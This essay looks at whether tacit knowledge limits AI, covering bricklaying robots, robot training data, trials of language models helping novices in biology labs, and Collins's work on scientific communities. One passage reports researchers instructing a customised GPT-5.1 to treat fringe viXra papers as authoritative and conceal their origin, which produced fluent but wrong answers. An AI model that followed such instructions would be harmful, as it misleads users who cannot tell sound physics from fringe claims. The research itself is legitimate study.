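In an interview for IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (2026), the company's founder, Salar al Khafaji, locates the vibration elsewhere, in the nozzle that squeezes out mortar. One of the robot's arms places the bricks and the other holds this nozzle. Because mortar sometimes behaves like a solid and sometimes like a liquid, the nozzle constantly adjusts its vibration and the mortar's flow. This may be a separate mechanism from the one La Nación describes, or a different account of the same one. If the nozzle does the job of the bricklayer's hand, the company copied the effect of the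 hand's movement rather than the movement itself.

Measurements of skilled workers can also help train novices. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada had masons wear sensor suits while they built a wall of concrete blocks. The university's *Researchers using AI to learn from expert bricklayers* reports that the experts got much more done with less stress on their bodies, and did not follow the ergonomic rules that novices learn. They swung the blocks more than they lifted them, and bent their backs less. Inside Science reports that the researchers were working with the masonry trade to turn such findings into a list of do's and don'ts for apprentices. Apprentices who read the list still have to practise, but they know what to work on.

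### Learning from demonstrations

Monumental's engineers studied the video themselves and then designed a machine. In learning from demonstration, a model instead learns directly from recordings of someone doing the task. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) describes teleoperation, the usual way to make such recordings. A person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through every movement of a task, such as folding a towel. Cameras film the scene from several angles while the robot records the position of each of its motors.

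Training then works much like next-token prediction. The model receives the camera images and motor positions from one moment and predicts the movement the person made next. The penalty grows as the prediction gets further from the recorded movement. When the trained robot works by itself, it carries out the predicted movement, takes new images and predicts again.

Ordinary video does not record motor positions. To train a robot on cooking videos, a researcher would have to work out from flat images how each finger moved in three dimensions. Computer programs can do this roughly, but Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks nobody will manage it precisely enough in the foreseeable future.

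Video also doesn't record force or touch. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether it grips lightly or almost hard enough to break the shell. In bricklaying, the same downward movement takes more force when the mortar is stiff. *Dynamic robotic bricklaying force-position control considering mortar dynamics for enhanced consistency* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore deals with controlling a robot's force as well as its position.

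Teleoperation recordings can also miss skill that depends on touch. If the controls don't let the operator feel what the robot touches, she has to work by sight, and the recordings will contain only the skill she has when working that way. Sensors in a robot's fingers can record pressure and slipping, but they can't add this information to existing videos.

### One slip in a hundred

Demonstrations also contain few mistakes. Someone who is good at folding towels rarely drops a corner, so the recordings rarely show how to pick one up again. If the robot drops a corner, it causes a distribution shift by putting itself in a situation that its training data hardly cover, and its next movement is more likely to be wrong too.

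Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a job takes 200 movements, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing it is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. If the robot got 99.9% of its movements right, the chance would be 82%. But a robot that still slips once in a hundred movements would do just as well if it noticed and corrected nine out of ten slips, because only one movement in a thousand would then go wrong for good. Learning to recover can therefore be worth as much as a tenfold reduction in mistakes.

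To teach a robot to recover from mistakes, a developer can let it work until it starts to fail, have a person take over, and add the person's corrections to the training data. Demonstrators can also make mistakes on purpose and then fix them. The developer has to collect this data deliberately, because people who record a skill usually want to show it going well.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg argues that robots have far less training data than they need. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest collection of robot demonstrations reported by August 2025 amounted to about one year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art,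 and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

The figure is a comparison of sizes and a poor forecast of how long collection will take, because the rate of collection can rise. If 10,000 robots recorded around the clock, they would collect 100,000 years of data in a decade. If companies collected one year's worth in the first year and doubled the amount each year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year.

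Robots may not need that much data. A twenty-year-old can fold a towel, lay a table and carry a full glass, which shows that dexterity is possible with far less experience, though not how to build a robot that learns as efficiently. A robot can also start with a model that has learned from text and pictures what towels and glasses are, so that it only needs its own recordings to learn how to handle them.

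Variety may be a bigger problem than quantity. A robot would learn little about shirts from a million recordings of the same towel. Thousands of industrial robots already work day and night, but Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data, partly because most of these robots repeat tasks such as welding car parts with hardly any variation.

### Simulation, video and practice

Simulation is one way to get more data. A simulated robot can practise much faster than a real one and never breaks anything. Goldberg accepts that this works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but considers it unreliable for handling objects. Whether a robot keeps hold of a glass depends on exactly where its fingers touch, how much the surfaces give and how slippery they are. An error of less than a millimetre can make it drop the glass. These details are hard to measure, so a simulation can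 look perfect and still get the physics wrong.

A developer may be able to work around this without an exact simulation by randomly varying the friction, weight and shape of the simulated objects. The model then has to learn movements that work across the whole range, and a real glass may fall within that range. This doesn't help with anything the simulation leaves out, such as the way wet cloth sticks to itself.

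Human video is another possible source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would close only about a third of the gap even if every minute showed hands at work. A more serious limit is that video doesn't capture precise movements. But a robot might still learn from video what to do and in what order, for example when cooking a meal, and learn the exact movements from a smaller set of robot recordings. This would resemble the pre-training and fine-tuning of a language model.

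Robots can also learn in the real world, through reinforcement learning or from recordings of their ordinary work. Goldberg prefers to start with robots that do one useful job and to record everything they do. Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, handled more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. The company used the data to improve the machines and to help them learn a very different task, stacking packages.

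The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. If this figure is for a single machine, it drops at most about one package in a hundred. A dropped package doesn't affect the next one, but the same error rate would be far too high for a job of 200 dependent steps.

Goldberg also recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering, in which separate programs handle tasks such as calculating an arm's path, and engineers can test each program on its own. Ambi's robots work this way, so he has a commercial interest in the advice. But he expects that models trained on enough data will one day do without such programs and make general-purpose robots common. His argument therefore supports the weak claim that existing data lack what robots need, and goes against the strong claim that no data could supply it.

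### Robots on building sites

Monumental takes much the same approach as Ambi. By summer 2026, it had more than 150 robots and had used them to build the brickwork of over 100 homes in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to IO+'s *Monumental raises $32M* (2026), its software plans the position of every brick and mortar joint in advance, matches this plan to a three-dimensional scan of the site, and logs everything the robots do. Deciding where a brick goes is difficult even for experienced masons, who use string lines and surveying instruments. Much of the robots' success may therefore come from replacing that part of the skill with explicit calculation, and only some from copying bricklayers.

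The robots could not build corners at first, so the company paid masons to do them. The robots can now build corners and leave gaps for window frames, but they stop when a mason has to fit a lintel, the beam that supports the wall above an opening.

Unfamiliar materials have also caused trouble. In *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, Wessling (2026) describes how the company learned a few weeks before an early job that the bricks would be completely black. Its vision model had been trained on red bricks and some lighter ones, and it failed to recognise the black ones until the team retrained it on new pictures. Statisticians would call this covariate shift, because the bricks looked different from those in the training data but should still have been labelled as bricks. A bricklayer who had never seen a black brick would hardly have needed retraining to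 recognise one.

Building a hundred homes is good evidence that the robots can do useful work on real sites, but not that they match a skilled crew. As Bricks & Bytes' *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses* notes, public reports do not give the share of time the robots are working or their speed compared with people.

Bricklaying may also be an unusually favourable case. Construction Physics' *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* draws on thousands of issues of old trade journals and concludes that automation on building sites has rarely succeeded except where a machine could repeat one motion along a simple path. Building a long, straight wall comes much closer to this than tidying a stranger's kitchen. Al Khafaji himself thinks robots that can build a whole house are probably decades away.

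### A test of practical questions

A person learning a manual skill can already feel with their hands, and may only need good advice. Researchers have tested whether language models can give such advice in biology laboratories, out of concern that models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

One widely used test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, knowledge that specialists usually learn at the bench. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts scored 22% on average on the parts they took. The latest models at the time of the article scored 55% to 61% without human help, about the same as teams of top virologists.

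The models must have learned these answers from recorded material, so a good deal of what specialists learn through experience is at least partly recorded in writing. But the test measures whether someone can pick the right answers to a question that an expert has already put into technical language. Many questions also have several correct options, and an incomplete answer gets no marks unless the examiner gives partial credit, which may help explain why people who do such experiments for a living scored so low.

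Novices also do better on questions like these with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of on-screen tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. This was higher than the experts' score, but it seems unlikely that these novices were better virologists.

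### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well novices could do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training and a general lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them anything else or told them which materials to use.

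Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence modelled on the work of producing a virus. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The table compares some of these results with those from the on-screen tests.

| | Novices with models | Novices with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen tests, overall | over 17% | about 5% |
| On-screen, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
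| On-screen, long-form virology | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Laboratory, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Laboratory, whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with models. Given how few succeeded, they calculate that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

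Other measures favoured the models slightly. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked in four of the tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

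### What held the novices back

The trial only partly supports the idea that the gap between the tests and the laboratory exists because models can pass on facts but not hands-on skill. Of the tasks, growing cells seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge, since people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it without a teacher.

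Video probably helped them a good deal. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys such techniques better than text. How much a learner gets from a record depends partly on what the learner already knows. A video of someone handling cells has no more information about force than one of someone folding towels, but a person watching it has been picking things up since infancy and can fill in much of what the camera misses, then correct the rest by practising. A robot that learns from the same video lacks this background.

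The models' advice caused more trouble in a DNA assembly task, where they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. This mistake has little to do with manual skill, because the right answer could have been written down.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. An expert would have caught many of the errors, but a novice often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or doesn't know what to ask next. Participants seem to have noticed the problem over time. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think them less helpful, while those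 without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly better at growing cells.

### Better advice from newer models

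The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a major obstacle, a similar trial with the newer models could turn out differently. But only another trial would show whether novices can turn the better advice into results.

Newer models still struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, up to the moment when the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The instructions did not point to the details that mattered. Biologists had checked the tasks, and each answer was marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria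 and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with plausible ranges from the low thirties to the high forties.

These scores may make the agents look worse than they are. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, reworked any task that a model solved too easily, and another good laboratory might have chosen a different experiment. The company also reports that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and that one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge to choose better. They struggled to work out for themselves which part of that knowledge applied. An experienced scientist could supply the hint, but a novice working alone usually could not.

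## Can a model share the judgement of a community it has never belonged to?

A scientist who can give a novice the right hint has usually learned from colleagues what matters and what to ignore. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge, and he has long doubted that machines can acquire it. As Chuma and colleagues recount, he argued in 1990 that expert systems can't hold knowledge embedded in social practice. In 2018 he argued that deep learning doesn't acquire social understanding either, however good it gets at recognising patterns.

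Collins and Thorne extend the argument to language models. They write that new scientific ideas begin as talk within small groups of specialists. Most of these ideas fail, and the group writes down mainly those that survive. A model trained on text therefore learns a field's settled conclusions but has little to learn from where specialists are still deciding what to take seriously. Their main example is a paper that specialists chose not to read.

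### A paper not worth reading

Late in 2010, a university physicist sent Collins a paper about LIGO, an American observatory that looks for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. LIGO compares laser beams that travel through long vacuum tubes. According to the paper, this could never work, because the effect would appear only if the light passed through a material instead of a vacuum. If that was right, an international project costing about a billion dollars was bound to fail.

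In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes emailing the paper to a dozen specialists and asking what they would do with it. Ten replied. One called it "professionally done", but none of them planned to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion. They had plenty of other things to read, and one had a folder of about 800 new papers he had not got round to. LIGO made its first detection in 2015, so they lost nothing by ignoring the paper.

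Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for the decision. Collins supplied the first, which is that training had taught the physicists to direct their attention elsewhere. The physicists supplied the other seven. Something about the style seemed wrong. They had not heard of the journal, the author, or any similar article by him. He had achieved little in science. The journal and paper kept citing the same small circle of people. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause physicists consider long dead.

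### How tacit were the reasons?

Collins and Thorne call these criteria almost entirely tacit, but the physicists stated seven of them in reply to an email. Several are also easy to check. Some of the physicists looked up the author or the journal on the web. On arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before peer review, Collins found that the author's last 40 submissions had all ended up under "general physics", a category physicists take less seriously than the others. The physicists could have found this too, and so could a program with access to the same records.

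The physicists didn't state how much each reason should count. As Collins and Thorne point out, someone could build an index of self-citation, but it is hard to know where to set the limit, and their own paper cites Collins a great deal. A learning program doesn't need anyone to set the limit, though, if it has enough examples of papers that specialists took seriously and papers they dismissed.

Such examples are scarce, because ignoring a paper leaves almost no trace. Scientists rarely cite most papers, so one without citations may be a crank's work or sound but uninteresting. To tell which, someone would have to ask the specialists, as Collins did.

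Software already does some of this sorting. *Automating the Horae* (2016) reports that arXiv's system flags papers on topics that physicists gave up on long ago. But it can miss what every specialist knows. In 1996, Joseph Weber, whose rejected claims to have detected gravitational waves had started the field, published a paper linking his old results to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) adds that the same paper passed arXiv's automatic screening in 2015. Specialists ignored the paper because they no longer trusted Weber, and nothing in its text showed that.

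A 2015 screening program is a poor guide to what current models can do. Historians and sociologists, including Collins, have since written at length about Weber's reputation, but a model trained on text from before 1996 would have had much less information about it.

Someone who relies on written sources can also mistake a settled dispute for an open one. In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" online about the dangers of AZT, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. According to Collins, hardly any mainstream scientists disputed giving it to pregnant women for a short time. But a few outsiders kept publishing objections, so a reader without contacts in the field could easily have thought the question was still open.

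Current language models seem to follow the scientific consensus on famous questions. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no. The researchers attribute this to the strength of the written consensus or to manual corrections by developers. By their argument, models should go wrong only when a dispute is too recent or too obscure for the consensus to have been published.

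### Letting models listen

Collins and Thorne argue that models miss specialists' conversations because they learn mostly from text and aren't included in meetings. Both could change. The researchers accept that models can now handle speech, and they imagine placing one in a community of physicists, where it might pick up understanding from conversation as Collins did. They also suggest using such models to study how people learn from a community, through experiments that would be unethical to perform on people.

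The first of their two reservations is that the model would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that specialists complete before they join a small field. People learn in a structured order, whereas a model's training data are haphazard. This seems to be a practical difficulty, because a developer could first train a model on textbooks and ordinary physics papers and then fine-tune it on a group's discussions, which is roughly the order in which a physicist learns.

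Their other reservation is about control. Specialists keep out a great deal of nonsense by limiting who takes part in their discussions. If models learned continually from all kinds of speech, nobody could check it all. A laboratory that recorded only its own meetings would not have this problem, but its members might speak less freely about a colleague's weak paper if they knew they were being recorded.

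This concession limits Collins and Thorne's claim to what models currently receive, so it is closer to the weak claim that existing data lack something than to the strong claim that no data could supply it.

### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tried to show that models fail on questions nobody has written about yet. They used the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to box B.

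A contestant who wants the car should switch. In 300 games, the car will be in box A about 100 times and in one of the other boxes about 200 times. Since the host always reveals a goat, switching wins the car in all of those 200 games. Staying with box A wins it only 1/3 of the time.

In 2023, Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's question online or developers had inserted the answer, not because the model had become better at reasoning.

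To test this, they needed a question that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025, they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who agree to play the Monty Hall game. A contestant has chosen box A, and the host has shown a goat in box C. Should the contestant switch boxes? All 20 models recommended switching to box B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only as background or to say that it didn't change the odds.

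The researchers also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They kept ten of the 14 replies, and all ten suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car, for example because it gives milk. If the contestant wants a goat, staying with box A is twice as likely to win one as switching to box B. One person did even better by choosing box C, where the goat was already in view. Two others wrongly thought the odds were now even, a mistake the models did not make.

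The difference is too large to be chance. Two of the excluded replies gave no explanation and two disputed the original solution. Even if none of these four people had thought of the goat, ten of 14 people did, compared with none of the 20 models. But the models were not 20 independent cases, since six were versions of ChatGPT, four were versions of Gemini, and all received the same single prompt.

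The comparison also wasn't quite fair. The people had just heard the ordinary problem and its answer, so they had good reason to suspect that the apocalypse mattered. The models received only the question, which names the Monty Hall game, where the aim is to win the car. Recommending a switch is reasonable if one assumes that the survivors still want the car, though a better answer would have mentioned that they might prefer the goat.

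The question also doesn't depend on knowledge held only by a closed group of specialists. People have written plenty about what goats provide and what disaster survivors need, and the models had surely learned it. They failed to apply it to this question, so the test is weak evidence that their training data lacked anything.

### New writing or better reasoning?

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would answer the apocalypse question correctly within a year or two, because their paper would add the answer to the written record. The models in the test are now well over a year old, and there seems to be no published retest. A correct answer from current models would not show which explanation is right, since both predict it. Only new, unpublished variants of the question can distinguish them.

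Collins has already tried one in which the doors stay opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which shows where they are. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Discussions of Fraser's glass doors may have helped the model, but it would have had to work out that droppings can reveal a goat's position just as glass can. This counts against the view that models fail whenever a question is new.

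*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a riddle that spread online in early 2026. Someone asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The post drew hundreds of comments, so a model trained afterwards may simply have read the answer.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on several wordings of the riddle and on two similar scenarios. The researchers measured whether "walk" or "drive" was the more probable next word, which gave the models no chance to reason in writing first. Together, six of the models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. Its training data end in 2024 at the latest, so it can't have learned the answer from the discussion in 2026.

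The same model can also succeed or fail depending on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the riddle together with STAR (situation, task, action, result), a framework from job-interview coaching. With STAR alone, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and then in 100 out of 100. When STAR was part of much longer instructions, the model recommended driving in 30% of trials with one version and never with another. The training data were the same each time, so neither new human writing nor a lack of it can explain the difference.

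One explanation for the failures is that a prominent detail has too much influence on the answer, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias. The prompt gives a distance of 50 metres but doesn't say that the car must come too. Consistent with this explanation, *The Model Says Walk* found that hiding the distance moved every model towards driving.

Collins and Thorne describe a related problem, overshadowing, in which people have written so much about a standard case that a model overlooks a change to it. They cite Nikhil Anand, who asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's cat in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box. GPT-4o still put the probability that the cat was alive at 50%, as in the standard thought experiment.

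Other researchers have found the same weakness more systematically. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating a memorised solution that no longer fitted. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models recommended switching in a version of the Monty Hall problem where staying was correct. When the researchers disguised classic probability problems without changing their structure, scores fell by more than 20% on average.

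A fall of that size from nearly perfect scores may still leave most answers right, even though the wording was new. Researchers also sometimes choose puzzles because models fail them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses famous puzzles that people edited to make them trivial. They checked whether large models still gave the old answer, and tried again if the models did not. The resulting collection shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

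Overshadowing is therefore real, but it results from too much text about a familiar case. The argument about specialists' talk concerns questions on which there is too little text, so evidence of overshadowing does not support it.

### Passing as a physicist

The best evidence that language can convey a community's knowledge comes from Collins's own experience. He spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, talking about their work over coffee and at conferences. Although he could not do their calculations, build their instruments or contribute to their papers, he found that he could take part in their technical discussions.

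He named this ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, define it as the ability to speak the language of a practice. A person can acquire it by spending time with practitioners, without doing the work themselves. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. At their boldest, they claim that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

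The idea came out of the debate with Dreyfus about whether intelligence requires a human body. Collins imagined raising a lion cub that could converse. Its legs would be the wrong shape for sitting in a chair, but it could learn from the people around it what counts as a chair. The community needs some members who sit in chairs, because otherwise nobody would talk about chairs in the right way, but a particular individual doesn't have to sit in them.

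An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then LIGO's director, shows how demanding this expertise is. Barish argued that the team had already reduced noise far enough in a prototype with 40-metre arms, and that the full detectors' four-kilometre arms, 100 times longer, would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the detector. It had not, although the full detectors would. Collins then asked whether there could be noise that depends on the configuration. "Of course," Barish replied, but he considered it a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Collins was relying on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he knew the subject well enough to find the gap in Barish's argument.

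Collins later tested his expertise formally in an imitation game modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them in writing. Nine other specialists then tried to tell which answers came from the real physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins, according to *Faking it for physicists* (2006).

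He repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more participants. The markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32. The table gives some of the results from Collins.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
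| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

Collins scored almost as well as the specialists, while the astronomers did little better than the social scientists. The astronomer who did best had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers in the field for review committees. This supports Collins's view that occasional reading can't replace long immersion. But a model can read the whole published literature, so the astronomers' scores are a poor guide to what it could learn from reading alone.

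The tests had important limits. Collins and Evans explain that the first excluded mathematical and personal questions, such as who had supervised someone's doctorate, and that they edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that mathematics is central even to experimental physicists' work. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from another field assess a technical paper than a sociologist who can talk like a specialist. Both objections concern how close Collins came to being a physicist, but he still learned a great deal without doing any physics.

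If conversation alone can take someone this far, a language model is not kept from a community's judgement by lacking a body or a laboratory, though it may be by lacking the right conversation. Collins and Evans stress that language is a social practice full of tacit knowledge, so they would not accept published papers as a substitute for that conversation. A direct test would be to add a current model's answers to an imitation game with new, unpublished questions and have specialists mark all the answers without knowing their source.

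### What faded when he stopped talking to them

By 2015, Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, and he used the second test to see what expertise he had lost. He thought the physicists had got one question wrong, about why someone might build a detector underground. He remembered the main reason as avoiding changes in gravity caused by moving air, but since he had become less involved, specialists had decided that tiny ground movements were a much bigger problem.

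Collins considers this a perfect example of what happens when someone loses touch with a community, but the change was also in print. He quotes a review article from 2000 that gives the old view and one from 2011 that gives the new one. A model trained on both could have learned of the change without speaking to anyone, although it might have given the older answer, as many models did with Vietnam's provinces. Collins thought a short conversation would have been enough to catch up on technical points like this.

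He felt a greater loss in no longer knowing whom to trust. In the first two days after LIGO's detection in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from 45 people. He knew roughly 20 of the senders, and estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he didn't know the sender, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message. When he told one physicist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird, the physicist agreed, but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it.

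This is much better evidence for Collins's view of community than the Monty Hall test. Collins understood the physics well and had the written messages, but still couldn't interpret them as a member would. Yet the missing information was about particular people, and long records might reveal some of it. A model with access to 20 years of a group's emails could compare what each member claimed with what turned out to be true, or see whose objections the others took seriously. It would probably miss much of what people say about one another only in private.

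Passing the test did not make Collins a member either. He and Evans write that his expertise did not entitle him to a say in technical decisions, because he was there as an analyst, not as a scientist. A model could similarly predict what a community would decide without taking part in the decision. A good prediction is enough for someone who only wants to know whether specialists would take a paper seriously, but it is no help where specialists haven't decided yet.

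### Judging which research will matter

Specialists have to notice the rare strange idea that deserves attention, as well as filter out bad papers. Two of the physicists who dismissed the LIGO paper acknowledged the risk of missing such an idea, and one of them mentioned "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne argue that statistics drawn from existing text can't replace this judgement. A new idea is by definition rare in that text, so a model that ignored whatever was unusual would rule out every innovation.

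This is a good objection to a program that only measures how common an idea is, but a language model can also compare a new claim with established results and look for errors. It is less clear how to train it to recognise promising ideas. Training it to predict which papers scientists will cite would teach it what the community likes, including its fashions and blind spots. Training it on which ideas turned out to be right would be better, but that may take decades to establish, and nobody knows how the ideas that everyone ignored would have fared.

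Physicists don't judge ideas by content alone. Weber twice got other physicists to examine or formally refute unorthodox claims they would otherwise have ignored, once because of his reputation and once because his claims threatened LIGO's funding. The same claims from a stranger might have got no response. Considering who makes a claim may be a sensible way to use limited time, but it also means that some of a community's knowledge is about who its members are, which is little help in deciding whether an idea is true.

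Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving many well-defined puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, where they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute. But even a field with settled methods can require judgement, since the agents choosing the next experiment in drug discovery and genomics often failed to apply knowledge they had.

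*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal physics test in which models may have failed in the same way. The researchers told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write this up for a journal. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low.

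A specialist would have objected at once, but the limit on a neutron star's mass is in any astronomy textbook, so the models hardly needed access to private conversations to learn it. The prompt also presented the discovery as fact and asked for an article rather than an opinion. Asking the same models whether the discovery was plausible would have tested their knowledge better.

### Ten papers from the fringe

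Collins and colleagues also showed how easily someone can make a model give fringe answers. They took papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. Two physicists chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Nobody has explained why the constant has the value it does, though many people outside the mainstream claim to have.

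Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic. The team then uploaded each set to a customised version of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, without retraining it. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The physicists then put the same questions to the ordinary model and the customised ones, and marked each answer out of ten for correctness.

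The ordinary model's answers scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions' answers scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack objects together. The ordinary model answered that there is no theoretical basis for this, while a customised version said yes and fluently described the fringe theories. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the difference without help.

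This shows that fluent answers can be unsound, and that a user may not know what instructions a chatbot has been given. It is poor evidence about a model's own judgement, because the model was following instructions not to use any. A physicist under the same instructions could write an equally misleading answer. The ordinary model's high scores suggest that it had learned the mainstream view from text, at least on questions that physicists consider settled.

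The team could have tested the model's judgement by giving it the same papers, without telling it to trust them, and asking which ones a specialist would take seriously. They could have mixed in sound papers by unknown authors, since a model that rejects everything unfamiliar would also score well on fringe papers alone. Recent papers would be best, because physicists' reactions to them would not be in the training data.

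## Do people supply what the data lack?

A physicist who ignores a paper because of what she knows about its author is using information that the paper does not contain. People often have such information. But for human judgement to fill the gaps in a model's data, using this information must also improve people's decisions, and it may not. Someone may give a relevant fact too much weight or let an irrelevant one distract them.

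### The broken leg

Psychologists were debating this question long before machine learning became common. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula does not account for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in most data, but someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

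Some psychologists thought that statistics could never adequately describe an individual. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Every case does have details the statistics leave out, but this is a reason to trust a clinician over a formula only if the clinician knows which details matter.

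Few details matter as much as a broken leg. A fact justifies overruling a 90% prediction that someone will go out only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A broken leg easily passes this test, but an impression that the professor looked tired probably doesn't.

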